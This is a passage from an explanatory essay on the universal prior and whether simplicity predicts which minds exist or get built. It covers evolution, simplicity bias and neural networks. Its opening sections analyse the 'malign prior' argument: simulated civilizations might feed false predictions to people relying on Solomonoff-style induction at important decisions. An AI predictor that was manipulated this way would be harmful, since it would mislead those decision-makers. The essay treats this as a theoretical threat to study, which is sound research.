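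Xu argues that a program that predicts accurately and then starts lying doesn't need an extra instruction for the lie, because the lie results from what the inhabitants want. The lie therefore doesn't itself make the program longer than one that is always accurate. The program does have to be longer if only some civilizations try this. If one in 1,000 does, selecting a universe where it happens takes about 10 more bits.

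A civilization can also limit its effort by making the attempt with a probability of only 1 per cent, which reduces its weight by about 7 bits. Christiano explained why it might accept that reduction in a later discussion, *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. If its program outweighs all rivals combined by 1,000 to 1, it has 99.9 per cent of the weight, and halving its chance of acting reduces that only to 99.8 per cent.

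### Comparing the two programs

A program that produces our data by simulating a civilization still has to select them from everything the civilization writes. It might specify the channel that carries our data, or the random choices that led the civilization to write them. This takes fewer bits than the direct program's locator, which has to distinguish our camera from every other place where one could read bits, including the inside of a star. The civilization writes only data used in important decisions made with the universal prior, so there are fewer alternatives to rule out.

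With invented figures, the two programs might compare as follows.

| Part of the program | Direct program | Through a civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Simple universe where life evolves | – | 130 |
| Output channel | – | 60 |
| The civilization's decision to try | – | 10 |
| Our physics | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Selecting our camera | 400 | 100 |
| **Total bits** | **2,400** | **2,300** |

The program that works through the civilization is 100 bits shorter than the direct program, so it has 2^100 times the weight. It needs 300 fewer bits to select the camera and 200 more to specify the civilization's universe, channel and decision. If it saved only 150 bits on the camera, the direct program would have 2^50 times its weight. Our physics takes 2,000 bits in both programs, provided that the civilization weights universes as the prior does, so the simplicity of our own universe doesn't affect the comparison.

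Xu estimates that the rule of the Game of Life takes about 4 bytes in the most favourable language. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the channel, and rounds the total up to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes, or 80 to 8,000 bits. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. His evidence is that ten live cells can grow forever and that a variant of the game has a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself, which is still very far from intelligent life.

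Xu guesses that a civilization would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, because few users have a reference machine that favours it. He also guesses that one decision in 1,000 is important. Together these restrictions save 30 to 40 bits, much less than 128, so the rest of the saving has to come from a shorter locator.

Xu thinks restricting attention to important decisions could save many bits, because the observations showing that someone is making an important decision with the prior would amount to at least a megabyte. But a megabyte of raw data may save much less than a megabyte of program length. If the direct program is 2,400 bits long, the restriction can't save more than 2,400 bits. A civilization in a universe at the top of Xu's range would lose to the direct program even with the largest possible saving. One reviewer of Xu's post complained that nobody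 had tried to estimate how many short programs contain such civilizations and how many contain people who use the prior.

### A rival without minds

Michael Cohen's *Response* points out that a program could make the same saving without computing a civilization. It could search directly for data that inform important decisions and output them in proportion to their weight under the prior. Such a program has no aims, so it would never output false predictions to influence those decisions.

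Cohen guessed how many bits each approach needs beyond the minimum for any program. He allowed the civilization 96 bits: 18 for it to evolve, 18 for the output to start only after that, 40 for a good guess about the channel, 15 for the decision to write important data and 5 for the decision to lie. He allowed the direct search 30. He later reduced the 40 to 25, but the civilization still needs 51 more bits than the direct search.

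Christiano disagreed with almost every step. The figures of 15 and 5 together imply that only about one civilization in a million makes the attempt, which he found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He had also argued in 2016 that a program that applies the universal prior must contain a description of the reference machine, and that describing this machine could take more bits than describing a simple universe with life in it. Cohen thought the civilization faces a similar overhead, because it must do the same computation with whatever its physics provides.

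Christiano's main reply was that a program could search for signals that a civilization has made easy to find, which should be simpler than searching for important decisions. A deliberate signal is plausibly easier to define than an important decision, but, as Cohen noted, the program must then specify which signal to read and how to turn it into bits. Neither wrote out a program, and their estimates depend on intuitions about very short code.

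### Whether they could find the channel

Cohen also argued that the inhabitants can't know how their universe produces output. The program writes to a tape that it never reads, so nothing they observe depends on the tape's contents. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally short one writes a 0 instead. He imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which writes 0, writes 1 or does nothing. The inhabitants have no evidence about which of the 3^80 combinations their universe uses.

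Christiano agreed that they can only guess, but said the direct program has the same problem. Of all the rules for reading bits out of our universe, only a tiny fraction read our camera. The people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy to read, while a civilization could build enormous numbers of signals and aim at many simple channels at once. If it guesses wrongly about whether a signal means 0 or 1, the program reading that channel outputs a string that matches nobody's data, so it doesn't affect any prediction.

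Christiano's reply seems right about how the weights compare. The inhabitants' ignorance adds bits to their program but doesn't rule it out. Their ignorance also gives them less reason to try to influence the prior's predictions, since they will never find out whether they succeeded. Christiano said he was most uncertain about whether any advanced civilization would want to try.

Minds also can't control some simple channels. A program that samples a cell from the first moment will have output a great deal before life exists. Xu answers that starting late adds little to a program's length, because some very large numbers have short descriptions, and that the direct program also can't start its output until someone builds the camera.

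The inhabitants also don't know which reference machine a user has chosen. In Christiano's story, they study many other civilizations and find that perhaps one in a million defines the prior with Turing machines. They then focus on users whose machine gives the inhabitants' universe a short program. A different machine would therefore favour different civilizations, but might not remove the problem.

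Xu suggests that users could use very precise historical data to choose their machine. No civilization could then predict the machine without simulating that history in detail. This protects the users only if such a simulation would take too much computation and the civilizations don't coordinate.

### Whether they could compute their users

No program can compute the universal prior, so no civilization in a computable universe can simulate someone who uses it exactly. The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, thinks this is a gap in the argument. A civilization could simulate people who use a computable approximation, but people who want answers in a reasonable time would choose one that favours fast programs, as the speed prior does. That approximation would give little weight to a program that computes an entire universe before it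 outputs anything.

The civilization also cannot simulate a user fast enough if that user runs the civilization's own universe among other programs. Suppose the user reads the civilization's output at step T of that universe. To see this in a simulation, the civilization has to simulate the user simulating it up to step T. This takes more than T steps, so the civilization learns what it should have written only after step T, when it is too late to write it.

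Commenters replied that one can often predict a procedure without running it. An expert who advises a government can guess how officials will choose among ten advisers without building a copy of the government. Christiano had already told Cohen that he was thinking of users who reason about the prior without running its programs. He accepted that the influence then depends on users predicting what such civilizations would do, and that the argument fails if nobody reasons this way.

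The difficulty is smaller for the exact prior than nostalgebraist suggests. If a device that gives exact answers appears in an otherwise computable universe, everything up to its first answer is still computable, including the camera's recording. A civilization could therefore copy the recording without computing the prior. It would need to know something about the prior to choose a lie that serves its aims, but a rough idea might be enough.

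### Cancelled, corrected or ignored

If many civilizations want different things, their efforts to influence the prior's predictions might cancel out. Xu doubts this, because a universe whose program is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's has 1,024 times the weight, so one civilization may dominate a given decision. If 100 civilizations were equally matched, each could try with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise leave it to the others. Christiano expected them to make such bargains to avoid wasting resources.

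In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth argued that civilizations that lie lose their weight, because Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to predict well in any computable world once it has enough data. The guarantee doesn't cover worlds that depend on the predictor's own output, because no program computes that output. Another commenter, apparently Christiano, replied that a civilization could limit its lies to important decisions where no correction arrives in time.

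Jessica Taylor, in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, describes a case where this could happen. People ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. Anyone who acts on the prediction immediately does so a year before the true answer is available to correct it.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than he used to but still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. He notes that a program in which a civilization intervenes at one particular moment has to specify that moment. Few moments have short descriptions, so the threat becomes rarer as time passes without an intervention, but it may take a long time to fade and is greatest around important decisions. Christiano, in what appears to be his reply, also accepts that the problem is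 unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

Vanessa Kosoy, another reviewer, thinks the problem could affect any powerful reasoner that prefers simple hypotheses about its own observations, not only Solomonoff induction. Such hypotheses need rules connecting the world to the observer, and the civilization gains an advantage by making those rules shorter. Kosoy therefore proposes using hypotheses that describe only the world, which would remove the need for those rules and most of the civilization's advantage. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, agrees that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the problem.

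### Which minds carry the weight

Christiano's argument is partly about the universal prior's weights, which are the same whether or not anyone uses the prior. The argument doesn't favour the simplest minds, because a simple universe contributes to the prior's weight on our data only if its inhabitants want to write those data. Suppose every civilization in one universe tries to do so, while in a universe with a program 10 bits shorter only one in a million tries. The shorter program multiplies the simpler universe's contribution by about 1,000, but the rarity of attempts divides it by a million, so the more complicated universe contributes about 1,000 times as much.

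This contribution is also separate from the inhabitants' own measure. Christiano assumes that tiny programs produce life. Finney predicts that no universe much simpler than ours produces observers as easily. These claims conflict unless our own physics has a program about as short as Christiano's tiny programs, or observers in the simplest universes are very hard to locate.

The comparison between the direct program and the one that works through a civilization also applies to an observer-moment in place of the camera's recording. If someone is about to make an important decision with the universal prior, most of their measure could come from a civilization that reproduces their experience. Wyeth compares this to arguing that God exists because it would otherwise be surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock. In a comment that he quotes, Dai imagines a civilization that builds a trillion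 physical copies of the decision-maker's planet, each with about as much weight as the original, so the decision-maker's neighbours would gain measure too. But if no civilization has any special interest in a person or their planet, working through one doesn't shorten the locator, and with the figures in the table it makes the program 200 bits longer.

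## Whether simplicity is a reason to think a mind probable

Finney, Leuenberger and Christiano all turn program lengths into odds, so that a program 10 bits shorter counts as about a thousand times more probable. These odds would be right if a machine fed with coin flips had produced the minds, but nobody has reason to think so. Anyone who uses m(x) as a probability therefore has to explain why we should consider shorter programs more probable.

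### Why long programs must be improbable in the end

One argument for treating shorter programs as more likely needs no assumptions about the world. The probabilities of competing hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 per cent or more. There are infinitely many programs, but only finitely many can reach any given threshold above zero, so every program beyond some length falls below it. Carlsmith calls this his favourite reason, because anyone who spreads ordinary probabilities over all programs eventually has to give longer ones less.

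Probability only has to fall "eventually", so it can rise with program length at first. Suppose there is exactly one mind for each program length, so that mind 1 has a one-bit program, mind 2 a two-bit program, and so on. The halving prior in this table halves the probability with each extra bit. The reversed prior uses the same probabilities but reverses their order for the first 1,000 minds.

| Mind | Halving prior | Reversed prior |
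|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2^(−1,000) |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2^(−999) |
| 999 | 2^(−999) | 1/4 |
| 1,000 | 2^(−1,000) | 1/2 |
| 1,001 | 2^(−1,001) | 2^(−1,001) |

Both priors add up to 1 and make every sufficiently long program improbable, but under the reversed prior the simplest mind is less probable than 999 others. The argument also works for lists that have nothing to do with programs. If we listed the same minds by the length of their Hungarian names, it would show that minds with extremely long names are improbable. So a prior has to favour the early members of some ordering, but the argument doesn't show that program length is the right one. Carlsmith imagines a gust of wind that scatters the probabilities among the programs at random, and sufficiently long programs are still improbable afterwards.

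We can get closer to the halving prior by assuming that programs of equal length should have equal probability. The number of programs roughly doubles with each extra bit, so the probability of each program must at least roughly halve per bit in the long run. Fair coin flips give programs of equal length the same probability, and Carlsmith finds them more neutral than a prior that rises for a while before it falls.

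However, the coin doesn't have to be fair. If it lands on 1 nine times in ten, the six-bit program 111111 has a probability of about 0.53 and the three-bit program 000 has a probability of 0.001, so the longer program is over 500 times more probable. In *Solomonoff induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg describes a theorem showing that, apart from a technical restriction on the machines, universal machines produce exactly the same set of priors from biased coin flips as from fair ones. We can therefore describe any of these priors as favouring short programs on one machine, or as favouring programs with many 1s on another.

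### Never much worse than a rival

Another argument is that the universal prior can't do much worse than any computable rival. This follows from the bound that makes Solomonoff's predictions reliable, which *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) also states. If a rival prior takes 1,000 bits to specify and gives some mind b a probability of 1/2, the universal prior gives b at least 2^(−1,001). No computable prior has the same guarantee relative to the universal prior.

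With enough data, this 1,000-bit handicap becomes negligible for prediction but not for ranking minds, and the same is true of the choice of machine. The guarantee is compatible with b having a probability of either 2^(−1,001) or 1/2, and it gives no reason to think that the rival prior is wrong about b. The reversed prior also has the same guarantee as the halving prior. The two never differ by more than a factor of 2^999 on any mind, so if one stays within a constant factor of every rival, the other does too.

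*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any continuation. It recommends putting background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data, so that the string is long enough for the choice of machine to hardly affect predictions. This is sensible for forecasting the weather, but in a ranking of all possible minds it would favour the minds that our science describes, because their programs could copy the relevant biology from the background knowledge.

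Carlsmith's argument for the prior combines these ideas. He assumes that some computable process generates your observations. Any universal machine can run that process if given the right program. You don't know which program is right, so you give every program some probability and drop the ones that make false predictions. That way, you never exclude the truth without a reason. Because there are infinitely many programs, you also end up favouring shorter ones.

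He thinks this at least explains why anyone would care about program length, but falls short of justifying the prior that people actually use. It amounts to the claim that Bayesian reasoning works eventually if you don't rule things out arbitrarily, and it doesn't support choosing coin-flip weights or a familiar machine such as a Python interpreter. He is not reassured either by the fact that the remaining errors are finite. He compares this to a student without her homework protesting that she would have finished it in some finite amount of time.

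### What the reliability theorem assumes

Solomonoff's method is reliable in the sense that its forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. Many writers suggest that this vindicates Occam's razor. As Sterkenburg reconstructs their argument in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity and are reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

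Sterkenburg objects that one can build the same predictors without mentioning program length. A source of data is effective if a program can approximate its probabilities from below. The predictors that average the forecasts of all effective sources, with positive weights set by a computable rule, are exactly Solomonoff's. Any such average converges to the truth if the true source is among those it averages. The argument therefore shows only that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source are reliable when there is one. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's theory rests on an assumption about computability, not on simplicity.

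The two priors in the table show what he means. Suppose the entries are now theories that predict a sequence of bits. A predictor's loss, also measured in bits, is one if it gave probability 1/2 to what happened, two if it gave 1/4, and so on. Sterkenburg proves in *Solomonoff induction* that averaging loses at most −log₂ w bits more than following any single theory, where w is that theory's initial weight. If theory 1 is true, the extra loss is at most 1 bit with the halving prior and 1,000 bits with the reversed prior. Both limits apply to the total over a sequence of any length, so both priors are reliable.

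If theory 1 is true, the halving prior limits the loss to 1 bit, while the reversed prior limits it to 1,000. The reversed prior has the same advantage if theory 1,000 is true. A defender of simplicity who prefers the halving prior for its smaller limit must therefore already expect simple theories to be true, and the theorem was supposed to justify that expectation.

Sterkenburg also points out that every prior favours what is simple by some standard. For any prior, we can design a code that gives short codewords to whatever is probable under that prior. In a code made for the reversed prior, mind 1,000 has a one-bit codeword, so nothing is simpler by that standard. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal prediction*, therefore considers it problematic to equate simplicity with compressibility.

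### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that the universal prior depends on the choice of machine and that no program can compute it. Defenders usually reply to the first objection that the predictions converge as data accumulate, and to the second that people can use computable approximations. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that defenders can't give both replies, because the approximations don't always converge.

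The reason goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Like Legg's proof, his argument constructs a sequence that defeats a given computable predictor. Each bit of Putnam's sequence is one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. For example, a predictor might give 0 and 1 equal chances forever. If we choose 0 whenever there is a tie, the sequence is all 0s. The predictor gives the first n bits a probability of 2^(−n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A different computable predictor might be certain of this sequence from the start. The first predictor always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 and the second always gives it a probability of 1, so their forecasts never get closer.

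The exact universal priors avoid this because they all give positive probability to every computable sequence. Approximations can't, so two of them may rule out different sequences. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another gives zero, it must also give positive probability to shared evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would mean assuming in advance that those sequences won't occur, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

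A referee suggested to Neth that a person could avoid this problem if their real probabilities were those of the universal prior and they used the approximations only to report them. Neth doubts that a person or a machine can have an uncomputable prior, since anything physical can plausibly represent and act on only computable ones. Sterkenburg adds that advice to approximate the prior is nearly empty, because any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and time limit.

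Neth's argument is about prediction. The reply about convergence doesn't apply to ranking minds, and approximation has a separate problem there, because no general method can show how much probability undiscovered programs add. Each program we find for a mind only raises the lower bound on its probability. If the shortest known programs for two minds are 2,900 and 3,000 bits long, someone may still find a 2,500-bit program for the second mind, which would reverse their order.

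### A box that solves the halting problem

Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, uses a story to illustrate his objection that the universal prior rules out halting devices. Aliens offer to sell boxes that can determine whether any given program halts, answering one question an hour. Earth's scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. Many people are ready to buy, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses UDASSA, so it concludes that the box has been right by chance and forbids the sale.

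Moshe Looks, a colleague of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, objected that the AI could still believe in a box that works for programs up to some length S. Dai answered that the AI would give such a box a probability of only about 2^(−S), because knowing the box's answers for all those programs is equivalent to knowing the first S digits of Ω, which are incompressible. Even if the box had been shown to work up to a very large S, the AI would put the chance that it also works for programs 100 bits longer at 2^(−100), while a person would think this much more likely.

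The AI would make better forecasts than the story suggests, though. Suppose the scientists take their questions from a fixed list. The answers to the first million questions follow from the number of those programs that halt, because we can run them all until that many have stopped and then know that the rest never will. This number takes about 20 bits, plus a few more in prefix-free form. A reasoner with the exact universal prior would therefore find a million right answers only mildly surprising and would be confident about most of the later ones. It disagrees with ordinary judgement about whether the box is right for *every* program of a given length, and testing this for programs 100 bits longer takes about 2^100 times as many questions.

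A more powerful reference machine doesn't solve Dai's problem. If the machine includes a halting box, its prior gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for machines with halting boxes. Dai had earlier proposed measuring an object's complexity by the length of its description in the language of set theory, but a prior based on that measure gives zero probability to a device that decides every set-theoretic statement.

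*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* extends the worry to every possible prior. Given a prior P, consider the first string to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is Knuth's notation for a number far too large to write out in digits. If P has a short description, so does this string, because "the first string to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3" describes it. A prior that respected all short descriptions should therefore have given the string a higher probability. A commenter replied that the string doesn't deserve a higher probability, because nobody can use the description to compute it. This reply works only for someone who already accepts that a description must be computable to count.

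Finney accepted the AI's verdict and said that the aliens must be cheating. He thought that people disbelieve in such boxes more because of mathematics than observation, and that anyone who admits one kind of uncomputable device has no natural point at which to stop admitting others.

How much this matters depends on what we mean by a mind. Every finite string has a program, so every observer-moment has positive probability, even one belonging to someone who has consulted a real halting box all their life. The prior assigns zero probability to agents and creators whose behaviour no program can compute, such as AIXI and Swinburne's God. Dai's story gives a reason not to treat that zero as evidence that they don't exist.

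### What people in a complicated universe would call natural

In May 2005 Paddy Leahy, another member of the "everything" list, objected that one can get any answer by picking the right measure. He suspected that if our universe were obviously very complicated, people would be writing papers in favour of "natural" measures that give more weight to complexity. Choosing fairly among all possible measures would require a measure over measures, then a measure over those, and so on.

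Finney agreed that the choice needed more work, but he didn't think our circumstances explain the appeal of simplicity. He pointed out that the universal distribution and Chaitin's work on complexity began as pure mathematics, decades before anyone used them to explain the universe. This argument fits Chaitin better than Solomonoff, who wanted a theory of induction and so was looking for a rule suited to a world where induction works.

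Finney also doubted that our universe is as simple as the prior would lead us to expect. Stephen Wolfram, who studied many simple computational systems, estimated that between one in 100 and one in 100,000 of them have stable structures with interesting behaviour, as the Game of Life does. Specifying one of these systems takes at most about 17 bits, and our physics seems to need far more. If Finney is right, people came to favour simplicity in a universe that is more complicated than it had to be, which weakens Leahy's suspicion. That would also weaken the case for the prior, unless our laws are simpler than they look or the simplest universes are lifeless.

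Because sufficiently long programs must be improbable, the inhabitants of a complicated universe couldn't keep giving more complex programs higher probability without limit. They could still use something like the reversed prior, with probability peaking at the complexity of their own universe. They would consider this prior natural, and no one could prove them wrong mathematically.

### No sample of minds

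A physicist who prefers simple theories can point to their successful predictions. We have no comparable record for minds. No experiment draws minds from the universal prior and counts which kinds appear, and each person observes only their own mind from the inside.

*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) tests the link between simplicity and probability on machines that aren't universal and that produce some simple outputs only rarely. For one of them, a finite-state transducer, whose only memory is its current state, predictions of probability from complexity were right only 63 per cent of the time when outputs were sampled uniformly. The paper concludes that a simpler hypothesis is still often more probable than a complex one, but that the reverse is not rare. If the processes that make minds resemble such machines, we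 would learn only a little about how probable a mind is even if we could measure its complexity exactly.

### Belief, existence and caring

Some of these objections apply only to some interpretations of m(x). In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai considers treating the weight of a possible world as a degree of belief, an amount of existence, or a degree of caring. The weight of a mind can be interpreted in the same three ways.

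If m(x) is a degree of belief, every objection above applies to it. Dai adds that a belief held before any evidence should express total ignorance, but a universal prior contains information about the machine used to define it, and he asks where that information came from. Evolution may have built useful information into our expectations, but it would then have acted like a learner with its own prior, and the same question applies to that prior.

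If m(x) is an amount of existence, some minds are more real than others, whatever anyone believes. Neth's dilemma then matters little, since how real a mind is doesn't depend on anyone computing it. Sterkenburg's argument also matters less, because it concerns what makes a method of prediction reliable. Leahy's objection becomes more serious, because there would have to be a fact about which measure is the true one, and nobody has found a way to discover it. Assigning zero to halting boxes would mean that worlds containing them don't exist, which Finney was willing to accept. We would still need a reason to expect to be one of the more real minds, and UDASSA simply assumes that we should.

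Dai leans towards caring, because arbitrary values are acceptable in a way that arbitrary beliefs are not. On this interpretation, m(x) is how much someone cares about what happens to x. *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* makes a similar proposal for many-worlds quantum mechanics, where probabilities become the degrees to which a rational agent cares about each of her future branches. Those degrees come from a theory of rational choice that David Deutsch and David Wallace developed, but no such theory determines how much to care about each possible mind.

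A reader asked Dai whether the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist would then be a matter of taste, and why people shouldn't care only about worlds where their wishes come true. Dai answered that people don't care in this way. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real probably wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets. *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* also treats probabilities as degrees of caring, so that being 90 per cent sure of heads means caring nine times as much about the futures where the coin lands heads. It raises the worry that nobody's beliefs could then be wrong, and argues that this doesn't follow. *Probabilities are not the right concept* criticises the usual definitions of probability and looks for a concept to replace it. Carlsmith calls the caring interpretation "simplicity as love" and distrusts people who adopt it without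 working out how it would affect their other beliefs.

Treating the prior as a measure of how much we care about each world removes much of the force of Leahy's and Neth's objections. The inhabitants of a complicated universe could care about different things from us without either side being mistaken, and people whose values differ don't have to agree in the long run. Giving no weight to worlds with halting boxes would mean not caring what happens to anyone in them, and a person could choose to care. But a mind's short program would then be only a reason to care about that mind, not a reason to expect to be it or to expect it to exist. The prior's weights are also hard to accept as values. Someone who followed them would care 2^2,000 times as much about one moment of a mind with a 1,000-bit program as about a human moment that takes 3,000 bits to specify.

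## Whether simplicity predicts the minds that evolution and training produce

Evolution produced every mind that people know well, and engineers now train neural networks that do some of the things minds do. Neither process feeds coin flips to a universal machine, which is the procedure that defines the universal prior. How often a kind of mind appears depends on the process that makes it, so the most probable mind under the universal prior could be one that no real process makes.

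Write P(x|E) for the probability that a process E, such as evolution on Earth or a company's training run, produces the mind x. If a program of L bits can compute the probability of everything E might produce, then up to a constant factor

P(x|E) ≤ 2^L · m(x)

This is the guarantee that the universal prior can't do much worse than any computable rival, applied to E. Suppose the program for E takes 1,000 bits and the shortest program for some mind takes 3,000. The process then has at most about a 2^(−2,000) probability of producing that mind. A process with a short description therefore can't often produce one particular complicated mind. But the formula sets no minimum probability, so the process may never produce the simplest mind. And if describing E takes a million bits, perhaps because of the details of an environment, the formula sets no useful maximum for a 3,000-bit mind either.

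Evolution could reverse the prior's ranking of two minds. Suppose mind A has a 1,000-bit program and mind B a 1,200-bit program, so the universal prior makes A about 2^200 times more probable. Evolution can reach B through ten successive changes. Each change helps the animal that has it and has an even chance of appearing and spreading in the time available, so B evolves with a probability of about one in 1,000. A also needs ten changes, but each is fatal without the other nine, so all ten have to occur in a single birth. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per birth, the chance of all ten is 10^(−60). Over 10^30 births, A evolves with a probability of at most 10^(−30), which makes B about 10^27 times more probable.

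### A wide space of minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a map of possible minds on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. Around the dot are minds greater than ours that we would still recognize as people, then whatever those might grow into, and then everything else. He warns against generalizing about all possible minds. Among just the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim about every mind has about 2^(10^12) chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true.

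The essay is about which minds are possible, not how probable they are. Knowing the size of the space helps little in predicting the next mind to come out of it unless we also know how minds are drawn. If every description of up to a trillion bits were equally likely, 99.9 per cent of draws would be fewer than ten bits short of the limit. Under the universal prior, the most probable single description would be one of the shortest. Evolution or a training run might produce minds whose descriptions are neither that long nor that short.

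We can often predict a mind from the process that made it, without considering program length. *Mind design space* gives the example of a randomly chosen human, who almost certainly feels anger and happiness, can see and hear, and speaks a language. People share these features because their ancestors faced the same pressures. These predictions work well for humans but don't carry over to minds with a different history.

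### Random inputs and simple outputs

Simplicity could still be a useful guide if the processes that make things tend to make simple ones. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) examines how often random inputs lead to each output of a fixed procedure, or map. In one map, the input is a sequence of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, and the output is the pattern of bonds that forms when the molecule folds.

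Their theoretical argument adapts the proof of the coding theorem, which gives common outputs short codewords, to a simple map that a short program can run on every input. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 gets a codeword of 11 bits, so its complexity can't be much more than 11 bits plus the length of the program. A complicated output must therefore be rare. No program computes K(x), so the researchers replace it with a computable estimate, K̃(x), and propose that

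P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

where a and b depend on the map but not on the output. They expect this to hold if the map is simple and nonlinear, has many outputs and has far more inputs than outputs. They tested it on several systems.

| Map | Random input | Share of outputs that half the inputs lead to | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A sequence of 55 letters | Under 0.1% | 0.32 |
| A cell's daily rhythm | 15 numbers in the equations | 2% | 0.31 |
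| A financial trading model | Random market movements | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| A model of plant growth | Rules for branching | 3% | 0.13 |

In all four, the common outputs were simple, and the formula gave a good estimate of the maximum probability at each level of complexity. The bias was much weaker than the universal prior's, at least in these units. With a = 0.32, ten more units of K̃ lower the maximum probability by a factor of about 9, whereas ten more bits of K lower m(x) by a factor of about 1,000.

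The formula gives only a maximum probability for each output, so a simple output can also be rare, as in the finite-state transducer whose outputs were hard to rank by complexity. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* partly explains these rare outputs. Outputs with probabilities far below the maximum come from simple inputs. Most inputs have no pattern, so these outputs have little probability in total.

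A map can also have strong biases unrelated to simplicity. Dingle and colleagues built a map from 32-bit inputs to 32-bit outputs using a 32-by-32 grid filled at random with 1s and −1s. Over half the inputs led to fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones. The grid's 1,024 random entries determined which outputs were common. When Dingle and colleagues made each row a shifted copy of the one above, the common outputs were simpler, but only if the first row was very simple.

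Evolution in a complicated environment may be more like the random grid than like RNA folding. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* acknowledges that researchers haven't yet determined which systems have a simplicity bias.

### What the experiments count as simple

For most of these tests, K̃ is a version of the Lempel–Ziv measure, on which common file-compression methods are also based. The measure counts the distinct patterns needed to build up a string. Dingle and colleagues average this count over forward and backward readings of the string, then multiply it by the logarithm of the string's length. They treat strings of only 0s or only 1s separately, because the usual method overestimates their complexity.

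This measure detects repetition, whereas K(x) is small if any short program produces the string. The first million binary digits of π have a small K because a short program produces them, but their K̃ is close to the maximum because they contain almost no repetition that the Lempel–Ziv method can use. Dingle and colleagues therefore exclude maps that produce many such outputs. The measure needs no reference machine, but it depends on how researchers encode a folded molecule or a plant as bits.

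The difference between K and K̃ could greatly affect which minds are probable. The search program described earlier is 10,300 bits long and might find a mind with a state of 10^15 bits. That state would be very simple by K because such a short program finds it, but if it had little repetition, it would be extremely complex by K̃. A bias towards low K̃ would then make this mind improbable, although the universal prior ranks it highly.

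### Proteins, RNA and yeast

Random inputs correspond to random mutations, but evolution also includes selection, which could cancel the bias toward simplicity. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues looked for this bias in 34,287 protein complexes, which are groups of protein molecules that stick together. They measured each group's complexity by the fewest types of contact needed to assemble it. Among complexes with six parts, the most common were simple and highly symmetric.

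To find out whether selection was responsible, they simulated the evolution of shapes that assemble themselves from square tiles. A genome specifies the tiles and which sides stick together. The simulation rewarded shapes for having 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size were equally fit. Only 17 of them look the same after a quarter turn, yet these 17 made up about 30 per cent of the results, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection can't explain this difference between equally fit shapes, which arose because random mutations produced the symmetric ones far more often.

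The researchers found similar patterns in natural RNA. Sequences of 30 letters can form about 3 million structures, but a database of 40,554 natural sequences contained only 17,603 of these structures, and the common ones were mostly simple. How often a structure appeared in the database correlated with how often it appeared among random sequences at 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. For sequences of 100 letters, with structures grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92. The researchers also varied 156 parameters in a model of how yeast cells divide. The natural yeast cell's behaviour was both the simplest and the most common they found.

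This is good evidence that evolution often produces simple molecules without selecting for simplicity, but much weaker evidence about brains. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect, and intelligence is plausibly such a trait. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer drawings that grow by a rule a little like an embryo's. But it explains that the bias will be harder to demonstrate in the development of real bodies, where data are scarcer and the systems are harder to analyse.

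The tile simulation also leaves out the kind of selection that matters most for minds. If a complicated brain helps an animal survive, it can spread even if mutations rarely produce it. Johnston and colleagues argue that a strong enough bias can outweigh differences in fitness, because a form that never arises can't spread. We don't know which effect is larger for brains. Simplicity might even help complexity evolve, because simple parts tend to keep working after a mutation, which makes them easier for evolution to combine and modify. A complicated mind could have many simple components.

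### Neural networks

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, a method called gradient descent.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies the theory of Dingle and colleagues to the map from a network's parameters to the function it computes. The theory should apply because there are many more parameter settings than functions, the map is nonlinear, and a short procedure can compute it by running the network on every input. The paper therefore predicts that random parameters will produce simple functions unusually often.

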